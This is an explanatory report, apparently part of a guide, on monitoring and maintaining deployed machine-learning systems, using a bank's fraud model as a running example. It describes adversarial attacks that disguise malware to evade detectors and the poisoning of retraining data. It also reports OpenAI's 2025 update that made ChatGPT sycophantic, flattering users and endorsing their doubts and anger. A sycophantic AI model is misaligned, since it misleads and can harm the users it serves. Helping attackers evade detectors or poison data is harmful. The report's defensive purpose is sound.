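Every class became more resistant to attack, but some lost much more accuracy on ordinary inputs than others. For cars, error under attack fell by 65.7 points and ordinary error rose by 4.3. For cats, error under attack fell by only 17.3 points, and ordinary error rose by 23.5.

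Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a simple version, a model sorts cases by a single number. That number has an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the compact class, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the spread-out class. If the classes are equally common, the best cut-off is about −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 3.0% of the other.

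Now suppose an attacker can move any case by 1 towards the other class. The best cut-off against that attack is about −0.34, the same as if the class averages were −2 and 2 and there were no attack. On cases the attacker hasn't moved, this cut-off misclassifies 0.4% of the compact class and 4.7% of the spread-out one. The average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the spread-out class's error rate goes from about twice the compact class's to about 12 times.

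*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets and network designs, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training reduced overall accuracy or robustness. Researchers are still looking for a better remedy, and *GF-Score* (2026), which measures the gap without attacking or retraining the model, lists several attempts from 2025 and 2026.

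These classes are possible answers, such as "cat" and "car", not groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a hardened face-recognition system might protect ethnic groups unequally, but their experiments did not test this. At the bank, group B would be affected if its honest payments varied more than group A's and were therefore harder to tell from fraud. After hardening the model, the bank should compare how often it makes ordinary errors for each group and how often attacks succeed.

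### Differential privacy and small groups

To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers usually keep any single record from having much effect on the model. For each record, the training program computes a gradient, which is the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that record. The program shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

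Differential privacy can lower a model's accuracy more for groups with few training examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with handwritten digits by cutting the number of training examples of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Normal training still reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, a well-represented digit. With differential privacy, at a total ε of about 6.2, accuracy was 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

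Clipping weakens the signal from rare examples. Early in normal training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. If single examples had gradients of those lengths, a clipping limit of 1 would shrink an 8's gradient to a twelfth of its length and a common digit's to more than a third. The 8s would lose the larger gradients that help the model learn a rare digit. Noise then does more damage to the 8s, because a batch of 256 examples contains only two or three of them. Clipping without noise gave 93% accuracy on 8s, so most of the harm came from combining clipping with noise.

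The same pattern appeared with real groups. When 500 of 30,000 training faces had darker skin, differential privacy reduced the accuracy of gender classification more for darker faces than for lighter ones. Accuracy also fell more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 tweets. Group size did not fully explain these losses, since in a test on wildlife photographs the private model still classified reptiles well even though they were relatively rare.

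At the bank, an overall score could easily hide such a loss, so the bank should check recall separately in each group.

The standard remedies for a small group, repeating its records in training or giving them more weight, also conflict with the privacy guarantee. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the mathematical limit doesn't hold for records treated this way. Each repeat would add to the record's total ε in the bank's privacy ledger. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) is an early attempt to prevent the unequal loss of accuracy within private training.

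### Fairness repairs and the people they protect

An owner can reduce a fairness gap by training the model to have nearly equal error rates across groups. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that this can reduce privacy for members of the group it is meant to help. In their main experiment, they generated 2,500 artificial records in four subgroups and trained models on half of the records. The table gives the accuracy of membership inference, which means determining whether a record was in the training data. Guessing would score 50%.

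| Subgroup's share of the records | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| 18% | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| 40% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| 40% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

The ordinary model performed worst on the smallest subgroup, which had only about 25 training records. The fair model, which was trained to equalise error rates, largely memorised those records, and accuracy on them rose from 50% to 79%. The largest gap in error rates fell from 37 percentage points to 0.1 on the training data, but only from 43 to 27.5 on new data. An owner who measured fairness only on the training data would have missed the remaining gap.

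Averaging would also have hidden the privacy loss, because the attack's accuracy, weighted by subgroup size, rises only from 52.7% to 52.8%. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) likewise warns against relying on aggregate results, and it gives each record its own risk score. Chang and Shokri gave the attacker the best cut-off for each subgroup, which in practice requires knowing the training data, so their figures are close to a worst case.

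A more recent test on pictures of faces seems to contradict them. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on data in which one gender outnumbered the other nine to one, then repaired the models to reduce their bias. They tried two attacks, one to infer whether a picture was in the training data and the other to infer the person's gender. The table gives the accuracy of each attack when it used the original model, the repaired model or both.

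| Pictures | Attacker's aim | Original | Repaired | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Membership | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| UTKFace | Membership | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| FairFace | Membership | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| UTKFace | Gender | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| FairFace | Gender | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |

The repaired models leaked less than the originals when attacked alone. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the repaired models' lower confidence on most of the training data, which gives an attacker less information. Their result doesn't refute Chang and Shokri, because it is averaged over everyone, and the increase in leakage that Chang and Shokri found was in a subgroup too small to noticeably change an average. The two studies also used very different models and data.

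The last column is more worrying for a system that its owner keeps repairing. The repair shifts the model's scores differently for members of the majority, members of the minority and people outside the training data, so an attacker who compares the two versions can learn more than either reveals alone. Compared with attacking only the original model, this improves membership inference by under 2 points. It improves gender inference by almost 19 points on CelebA and 11 on UTKFace, but by under 2 on FairFace.

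As with any update, an attacker could save the old model's answers and wait for the repaired one, but here the attacker could also report the bias to prompt the repair. Tian and colleagues note that organisations often keep old versions for audits, so the earlier model may still exist. Differential privacy at ε = 0.85 cut the combined attack on CelebA to 53.4% for membership and 57.3% for gender, but it made the classifier less accurate. The paper also cites earlier work in which fair models tended to be easier to attack, so fairness repairs may weaken robustness as well.

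### Retraining and hardening over three years

All these experiments compare models at a single moment. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how robustness changes as both malware and detectors age. They trained a program to disguise Android malware, without altering what the malware does, by choosing changes from a list. They tested it on seven detectors using the Hypercube apps from 2021 to 2024. The program had up to 20 tries per app and received only the detector's verdict. The table compares its success rate with that of changes chosen at random from the same list.

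| Age of the detector | Trained attacker | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from the training year | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 87.6% |

Even random changes became almost twice as successful over this period, although the attackers did not improve. The detectors must therefore have become easier to fool as malware drifted away from their training data. This means ordinary drift weakens a detector's resistance to attack as well as its accuracy.

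The test included only malware that every detector caught before it was disguised, so the rise does not just reflect detectors missing more malware. But this also makes the later figures less representative, because by 2024 detectors trained in 2021 missed 95% of undisguised malware on average, leaving few apps to attack. The three-year figure covers only the detectors trained in 2021.

Adversarial training greatly reduced the attacker's success rate, as long as the attacker had no new capabilities. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the ways to alter an app. An attacker with full access to the detector succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that same half. When the same attacker could use all of the ways, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. The bank could face a similar jump if fraudsters gained access to a type of account that its tests didn't cover.

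A detector's robustness also depends on which attack it is trained against. In tests where attacker and defender had the same capabilities, training detectors against REPLICANT cut REPLICANT's success rate to 9.9% and that of an older, more predictable attack to 16.3%. Training them against the older attack instead left REPLICANT's success rate at 62.4%.

The most useful result for maintenance is a comparison of five ways to look after a malware detector over three years. Regular retraining meant labelling 400 apps each month that the detector had classified with low confidence, and adding them to the training data. The interleaved method also created disguised versions of each month's malware and trained the detector on them. The F1 and attack figures are averages over time.

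| Maintenance | F1 (0 to 100) | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Regular retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then regular retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Both interleaved | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Retraining almost doubled F1 but barely affected the attacks. Hardening the detector once greatly reduced attack success but barely changed F1. When the researchers hardened it and then retrained it on ordinary new apps, F1 recovered but attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, presumably because the new data contained no disguised malware to reinforce what the detector had learned from hardening. Interleaving hardening and retraining preserved nearly all of both benefits. F1 is almost the same in the last two rows, so an owner who monitored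 only F1 would miss the difference in attack success.

A determined attacker would probably succeed much more often than this table suggests, because the attackers in the test learned their methods at the start and never adapted. When McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to hardened detectors in the earlier test, it succeeded 9.9% of the time rather than 0.1%. The interleaved method's 0.6% shows that it preserved resistance to old attacks, which is useful, but doesn't show that it would stop new ones.

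The study covered one dataset and one fixed list of alterations, and it did not measure privacy or fairness. An F1 of 49 is poor in absolute terms. So the ranking of the five methods is more useful to the bank than the percentages.

### Corrupted retraining data

Regular retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the model, because some of the new data comes from them. A bank may increase that influence if it labels only the payments its model is unsure about. Suppose fraudsters make 100 of a week's 100,000 payments and investigators label 400. A random sample would include fewer than one of the fraudsters' payments on average. If the investigators instead label the 400 payments the model is least sure about, and those include all 100 of the fraudsters' payments, a quarter of the newly labeled data comes from fraudsters.

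Correct labels limit the harm, although the fraudsters' payments would still take the place of others that the model needs to learn from. The harm is worse if the bank treats every payment without a complaint as honest, because the next model then learns from missed frauds to let similar ones through. Missed jailbreaks could have the same effect when a detector labelled its own training data. McFadden and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoning under such selective labelling but did not test this poisoning themselves, so their good result for interleaving assumes that the new data is sound.

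Defences against corrupted data also affect privacy and fairness. Differential privacy can help because it limits how much one customer's data can change the model, which also limits what one dishonest customer can do. This protection weakens when many accounts act together, just as it does when one customer has many payments. Discarding unusual payments before retraining might remove some corrupted data, but it could also remove honest payments from small groups, which already have few examples in the data.

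The bank should therefore keep a set of carefully checked payments out of retraining and test every new version on it. The set should cover each customer group and each known type of fraud. Because fraud changes, the bank also needs to add recent payments from its random audits, which attackers can't steer as easily as a list of uncertain cases.

### One monitor for robustness and individual fairness

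Two very similar payments should normally get the same decision. If they don't, an attacker may have found a small change that fools the model, or the bank may have treated similar customers differently. The second would breach individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a monitor that checks for both problems.

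The owner chooses a distance r within which two inputs count as similar, and a distance s beyond which two outputs count as different. Clemont stores every past decision. For each new decision, it searches for earlier inputs within r of the new input whose outputs differ from the new output by more than s. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a person to examine. It doesn't need access to the model's internals or the correct answers, so it can run before anyone knows which payments were fraudulent.

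Gupta and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and on models that make decisions about people. They found inconsistent decisions in almost every test, even with models trained to be robust or fair, although those models usually made fewer. The robust model's violation rate was between a fifth and a quarter of the ordinary model's on two sets of photographs, but hardly lower on another. Checking a decision took from under a millisecond to several seconds, but the largest images required at least 65 gigabytes of memory.

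An alarm proves that the model is not consistent everywhere, at least by the chosen distances. The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is consistent everywhere, because the monitor compares only inputs it has received. A fraudster's disguised payment would not trigger an alarm if it resembled nothing in the records. A model that flagged every payment would not trigger one either, since its decisions would be consistent. Individual fairness also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If group B's honest payments tend to differ from group A's, the model could treat similar payments alike and still wrongly flag group B more often.

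The number of alarms can be misleading too. Gupta and colleagues distorted some pictures and found that stronger distortion usually led to fewer violations. They suspect that the distorted picture no longer counted as similar to the original, so the monitor had nothing to compare it with. At the bank, the alarm rate would probably rise even if the model never changed, because the monitor could compare each new payment with more past ones, up to 100,000 after a week and 5.2 million after a year. To track a trend, the bank should compare each payment with a fixed number of recent ones, all decided by the same version of the model.

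Some violations are unavoidable. If the bank flags payments that score above 0.50, two nearly identical payments could score 0.499 and 0.501 and get different decisions. Choosing the distance r is also a judgment about fairness, since someone has to decide which differences between customers should matter.

### Privacy costs of monitoring

Clemont helps with robustness and fairness but weakens privacy somewhat. Gupta and colleagues point out that it needs to keep all past decisions, while a group fairness monitor can discard them and keep a few statistics. To compare error rates each week, the bank needs only four counts per group: frauds caught, frauds missed, honest payments flagged and honest payments passed. With two groups, that is eight numbers a week, compared with 100,000 payment records for Clemont.

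Other checks also depend on sensitive records, including individual scores, group membership and saved copies of old models. The bank's list of people whose data it used in training is especially sensitive, because anyone who stole it would learn who those people are without needing a membership attack.

Storing less data also limits what the bank can check. If it keeps only weekly counts, it can't recalculate a gap between groups after redefining them, or see whether a few customers account for most of the false flags. It could keep detailed records for a fixed period and only counts after that. During that period, group membership could be stored in a separate file that few employees can open. The period must be long enough for late fraud reports to arrive.

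Published results can also identify people. If a report shows one false flag in a group of three customers, someone who knows the group may guess whose payment it was. Before publishing, the bank should combine very small groups or add noise to the counts. It should also record each noisy release in its privacy ledger.

### Tests to run after a repair

The table lists the checks that matter most after each common repair. Every repair also calls for the ordinary accuracy test on recent data.

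| Repair | Resistance to attack | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attacks and capabilities absent from the training | Membership test, with results for each group | Ordinary errors and attack success in each group |
| Differential privacy | Archived attacks and the strongest new one | Planted-record audit and ledger total | Recall and false-positive rate in the smallest groups |
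| Fairness constraint or reweighting | Attack success in each group | Membership test for each group; old and new versions together | Error rates on customers left out of training |
| Retraining on recent data | Archived attacks that the last version resisted | Ledger total; old and new versions together | New baseline for each group, including the checked payments |
| New cut-off | Attack success at the new cut-off | Usually no new test, as the scores stay the same | Error rates in each group at the new cut-off |

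The bank should run each test on the old and new versions with the same data and the same attacks, and set the acceptable limits before it sees the results. With this many tests, a false alarm is quite likely, so the bank should repeat a failed test on fresh data before rejecting the repair.

The results apply only to the version tested. If the new model fails the fairness test and the bank retrains it on reweighted data, that produces a different model. The bank must then repeat the attack and membership tests, even if the previous version passed them.

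## Tracing an alarm to its cause and choosing a response

An alarm shows that a measurement has changed, but not why. In their survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues imagine a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off because page visits by younger customers have dropped. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in more older shoppers, the owner can ignore the alarm. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model needs retraining. If somebody has changed the data format, the owner should repair the data feed instead of retraining.

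### An order of diagnosis

The bank should begin with the checks that are cheapest and whose results could invalidate the later ones.

| Check | A clean result rules out | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data feeds, error logs and recent changes | Recorded faults and releases | Faults that no log records |
| 2. A fixed test set, run through the live system | A general change in the model, its cut-off or its software | Changes in the payments; faults that affect few requests |
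| 3. Current inputs against the baseline | A large change in the inputs compared | New correct answers for the same inputs |
| 4. New labels for a targeted sample | A large rise in errors among the cases sampled | Errors elsewhere |
| 5. Signs of attack | Crude or familiar attacks | Attackers who imitate honest customers |

The first step is to check for blank fields, stale data, changed units and anything staff or suppliers altered shortly before the alarm. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched to data software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers fixed the problem by changing the model's inputs.

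A fault found after an alarm may not have caused it. The bank can check by reproducing the fault in old payments with known labels and measuring how much worse the model does. Leest and colleagues used this approach on the music-streaming model, with several simulated faults at once. In one week, a fault that removed many customers' profiles barely affected the model, while a changed list of payment types did much more damage. In another week, repairing out-of-date activity records lowered F1.

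For the second check, the bank needs saved inputs and the model's original outputs. If the same inputs now give different outputs, something in the model or its software has changed. If the outputs match, the bank can look for changes in the payments themselves. The third check can show which payments have changed, so investigators know where to look for labels in the fourth check.

The bank checks for signs of attack last because broken software and unusual customers can produce similar patterns, and because the new labels show which frauds got through. If money is already leaving customers' accounts, the bank should first limit the damage, for instance by holding the affected payments, and run the checks afterwards.

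### One alarm at the bank

The payment screen normally flags about 1,890 payments a week. One week it flags 3,250, which sets off an alarm.

The engineers find that a data feed failed for several hours on Tuesday and left the country field blank in 4,000 payments. The model flagged 446 of these. When the engineers fill in the missing countries and score the payments again, the model flags only 76, about the usual rate. The fault explains 370 of the extra flags, but the remaining total of 2,880 flags is still higher than usual, so there must be another cause.

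Next, they run 10,000 saved payments through the live system. Every score and decision matches the one recorded at release, so the model and its cut-off have not changed.

They then compare the week's payments with the baseline. Instant transfers, which the bank launched after it trained the model, now make up 10,000 of the 100,000 payments. The model flags 1,179 of them, or 11.8%, and 1,701 of the other 90,000, which is the usual 1.9%.

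The extra flags could still be correct if instant transfers attract thieves. Investigators check a random 200 of the 1,179 and find 15 frauds, which suggests about 88 frauds among all the flags. Allowing for chance, the true number could be between about 50 and 140, but even 140 would mean that more than 1,000 of the flags were wrong. The investigators also check 500 random instant transfers that the model passed, and find no fraud. There could still be about 50 missed frauds among the 8,821 it passed, so the bank can't yet tell what share of the fraud in instant transfers the model catches.

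Finally, the engineers look for signs of attack, such as one device using many accounts or a series of small trial payments. An attacker could also trigger many false alarms to distract investigators from a real theft. But the false alarms here fall on long-standing customers making ordinary payments, and the confirmed frauds have nothing obvious in common.

The most likely explanation is that legitimate instant transfers look like the frauds in the old training data. Rolling back the model would not help, because it hasn't changed. The bank could raise the cut-off for instant transfers alone, have staff review the highest-scoring ones, and retrain the model once it has enough labels.

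### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

A fixed test set can mislead if it contains only one kind of case. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number was prime, and in the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

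The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "yes". It added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 showed the opposite change. The essay concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

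Chen and colleagues later revised their study to include 500 composite numbers. On the expanded test, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The table combines the original and revised results for GPT-4. The scores on composites are calculated from the other two columns.

| GPT-4 | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
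| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The 95-point fall on primes alone was therefore largely an artefact of the test, but a 33-point fall remains. The critics' composites were also unusually hard because none had a factor below 30, which is true of only about 5% of composites in the range tested. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were easy, which probably explains why the March version did much better in their test than in the critics'.

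The critics also distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which later training can change easily. The evidence on GPT-4 fits this distinction. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote only 4. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%, so skipping the steps could account for about 24 points of the 33-point drop. An owner who saw this drop should first try rewriting the instructions. Still, the critics acknowledge that a change in behaviour can break an application just as a loss of capability can.

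The bank's fixed test set needs both frauds and honest payments, with results reported separately for each. If it held only frauds, lowering the cut-off would look like an improvement in the model.

### Faults in the software around Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's language model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the model.

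The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from new code for choosing each word, which exposed a hidden bug in other software that sometimes discarded the most likely word. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, although the fix took longer to reach some platforms. It reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September.

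Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults behind the decline affected platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

A small test would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, only about 4 of 500 test questions would have been affected, and the score would have fallen by less than a point even if all four answers were wrong. Individual users could fare much worse than this average, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic responded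 by developing more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the live system.

### Changes made by a model's provider

A company that rents a model from a provider may not know when the model changes, so it should check the provider's status page early in the diagnosis. The page may not give a cause. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), for example, announced an investigation on 27 October, but its first notice did not explain what had gone wrong.

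Customers can also monitor a rented model cheaply. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and compared the average probabilities over time. They found 37 suspected changes. At one OpenAI model's prices, this would cost $0.14 a year per service, compared with $332 for an hourly run of a small mathematics test.

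Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that detects model changes from the text alone. It looks for inputs where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's response, so even a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears. The bank could apply the same idea by making sure its fixed test set includes payments that score very close to the cut-off.

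Both methods detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters, so after an alarm the customer still has to test its own application. A test of the model alone can also miss changes in the product built on it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. None of these would have affected a program that called the model directly.

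Switching to another model is rarely a quick solution. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working application in the past year, 70% said the switch took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the old model.

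### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital turned the model off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the same model's alerts across four hospital groups, including Michigan's. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each group's first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

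Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If none of the patients who left had alerts, the share would have risen to 953/6,634, or 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or changes in existing ones.

The two published accounts interpret the alerts differently. The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls them spurious and attributes them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis during the pandemic, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that the remaining patients were sicker on average. So some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

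Switching off the alerts was reasonable even without an answer, because nurses were receiving more warnings than they could use and many of the procedures that followed a warning were designed for bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues also note that no sepsis warning system had reliably improved patients' outcomes, so the hospital probably gave up little.

### Comparing the responses

A broken data feed needs repair. For other causes, the bank has seven main responses. The times below are rough estimates for a bank that has prepared in advance.

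| Response | Cause it fits | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The model ranks cases well but flags too many or too few | Minutes to hours | Cannot restore lost ranking; fewer false alarms mean more missed frauds |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks cases well, but its scores no longer match real fraud rates | Days, once labels arrive | Cannot restore lost ranking; may suit one group and not another |
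| Retrain | New kinds of case, or new correct answers for old ones | Days to months | Learns from faulty or poisoned data |
| Roll back | A new model version or software change | Hours to a day | Does nothing if the outside world has changed; restores old weaknesses |
| Send cases to people | Unclear cause, or very costly errors | Hours, if staff are free | Queues grow; reviewers may trust the model too much |
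| Restrict use | Errors confined to one kind of case | Hours | Some customers lose the service; attackers move elsewhere |
| Withdraw | Harm exceeds benefit and no narrower response is enough | Minutes, if a substitute is ready | The substitute may be worse |

Moving the threshold changes which payments the bank flags, while recalibration changes what the scores mean. Under pure label shift, the bank can recalculate each score from the new fraud rate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and

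new odds = old odds × (odds of fraud now / odds of fraud at release).

If fraud falls from 1% to 0.5% of payments, the correction multiplies each payment's odds of fraud by about 0.50. A payment that scored 0.20 had odds of 0.25, which become 0.124, so its corrected score is 0.11. The order of the payments stays the same, but the bank will flag fewer of them if it keeps a cut-off of 0.50 on the corrected scores.

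Rollback is fast only if the old version still works and someone has practised restoring it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Formal tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A provider's customers may not be able to roll back at all, because providers retire old versions.

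Human review is limited by how many flags staff can check. If the bank's staff can check 1,890 flags a week, a week with 3,250 leaves 1,360 unreviewed. Reviewers can also make mistakes because of the model. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists became worse at finding disease when they relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms.

Restricting or withdrawing a system requires a plan for the cases it used to handle. If the bank stops offering instant transfers to customers whose payments score highly, it may exclude more of group B than group A. If it switches off the screen, it needs simpler rules to take over, and it should know their error rates beforehand. A replacement can also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

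### Why a privacy leak cannot be rolled back

Rolling back a model can stop a bad update from blocking more honest payments, and the bank can release the payments it wrongly held. But if the update revealed a customer's record, the people who obtained that record still have it, and the total in the privacy ledger can't go down.

A rollback can make matters worse, because outsiders get another chance to compare the two versions. If the bank retrained the model because a customer asked it to delete their data, rolling back also restores that data's influence.

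The bank can still limit further leaks by withdrawing the model, restricting who can use it or making its outputs less detailed. It can also make some of the stolen information useless, for instance by replacing card numbers and passwords, but it cannot do this for a diagnosis or a history of payments.

### Scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining

A bank that retrains on a schedule can book staff and tests in advance, and it will catch up with gradual changes that never set off an alarm. But it will sometimes retrain for no benefit and respond late to sudden changes. Retraining after an alarm avoids some of that waste, but it depends on the alarm working and on enough new labels having arrived. It can also go badly wrong if the alarm came from a broken feed or from an attacker who wants to influence the next model.

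The best interval balances the cost of retraining against the cost of using an ageing model. Suppose retraining and all the tests that follow cost £30,000, and an average missed fraud costs £200. With each week since the last retraining, the model misses three more frauds a week that a newly trained model would have caught. After T weeks, it misses 3T extra frauds a week, so the average over the interval is 1.5T. The cost per week is

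£30,000/T + £300 × T.

This is lowest, at £6,000 a week, when the two terms are equal, which happens at T = 10 weeks. Retraining every 5 or 20 weeks would cost £7,500 a week. The exact interval therefore matters less than avoiding a very short or very long one. The calculation leaves out frauds that a new model would also miss, because retraining can't prevent those.

If the bank retrained the model every 10 weeks, the next retraining would come five weeks after a sudden change, on average. The bank should therefore also use alarms, and diagnose the cause of each alarm before retraining the model. It should postpone even a scheduled retraining if the data checks fail. Each new version also needs tests for side effects on robustness, privacy and fairness, which may cost more than the training.

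The schedule also has to allow for switching to a new model. PayPal's head of AI products told VentureBeat that the company had decided to fine-tune less, partly because it has to repeat the work whenever it adopts a new model.

### Setting alarm limits from costs

A low alarm limit catches more declines but also causes more false alarms. The bank can choose between limits by comparing their expected costs:

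expected cost = chance of no decline × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm + chance of a decline × chance of missing it × cost of missing it.

Suppose the bank counts the frauds its model missed each week, once customers' reports have come in. At release, the model misses an average of 100 out of 1,000 frauds a week. The bank wants to detect a rise to 130, and it estimates a 5% chance that the model's performance has declined this much in any given week. Investigating a false alarm costs £2,000. Missing the decline costs £6,000, because 30 extra frauds at £200 each get through before the bank checks again a week later. The last column shows the effect of making a missed decline ten times as costly.

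| Alarm at this many missed frauds | False alarm when nothing has changed | Decline missed | Expected weekly cost, £6,000 per miss | Expected weekly cost, £60,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 15.8% | 2.5% | £310 | £380 |
| 115 | 6.6% | 7.1% | £150 | £340 |
| 120 | 2.2% | 16.2% | £90 | £530 |
| 125 | 0.6% | 30.5% | £100 | £930 |

For a limit of 120, the expected cost is 0.95 × 0.022 × £2,000 + 0.05 × 0.162 × £6,000, or about £90. This limit is the cheapest of the four when a miss costs £6,000, and it gives about one false alarm a year. When a miss costs £60,000, the cheapest limit is 115, which gives three or four false alarms a year.

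The percentages are based on the assumption that frauds are independent, so that only chance makes the count vary. Real counts probably vary more, because one criminal group may be behind many frauds, so the bank should check the false-alarm rates against its own past weeks. The 5% is also a guess until the bank has a record of previous declines. If staff begin to ignore alarms because so many are false, each false alarm does harm beyond the £2,000 spent investigating it.

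The bank could estimate the staff time needed to deal with a wrongly blocked payment, but it couldn't put a sensible price on treating one group of customers unfairly or exposing customers' records. For fairness and privacy, it should first decide how large a decline it is willing to risk missing, then collect enough data to detect larger declines without an unmanageable number of false alarms.

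## What laws and standards require of monitoring

A bank that sets sensible alarm limits may still have to convince a regulator, an auditor or a customer that somebody acted on the alarms. Laws and standards give a reviewer little to check this against. Some assign responsibility for monitoring, but they rarely specify what to measure or how often.

### NIST's account of monitoring problems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the main document on monitoring from NIST, the US standards agency. Published in March 2026, it describes problems but imposes no duties. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, in which about 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies.

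The document's main finding is that people across the field agree that monitoring is needed, but validated methods, best practices and shared terms are still at an early stage. This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't show how many organisations monitor badly, because nobody measured their practice. The finding also fits language models, the document's main concern, better than a model with one narrow task, such as detecting fraud. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already published a monitor for that kind of model in 2021, with a proven limit on false alarms.

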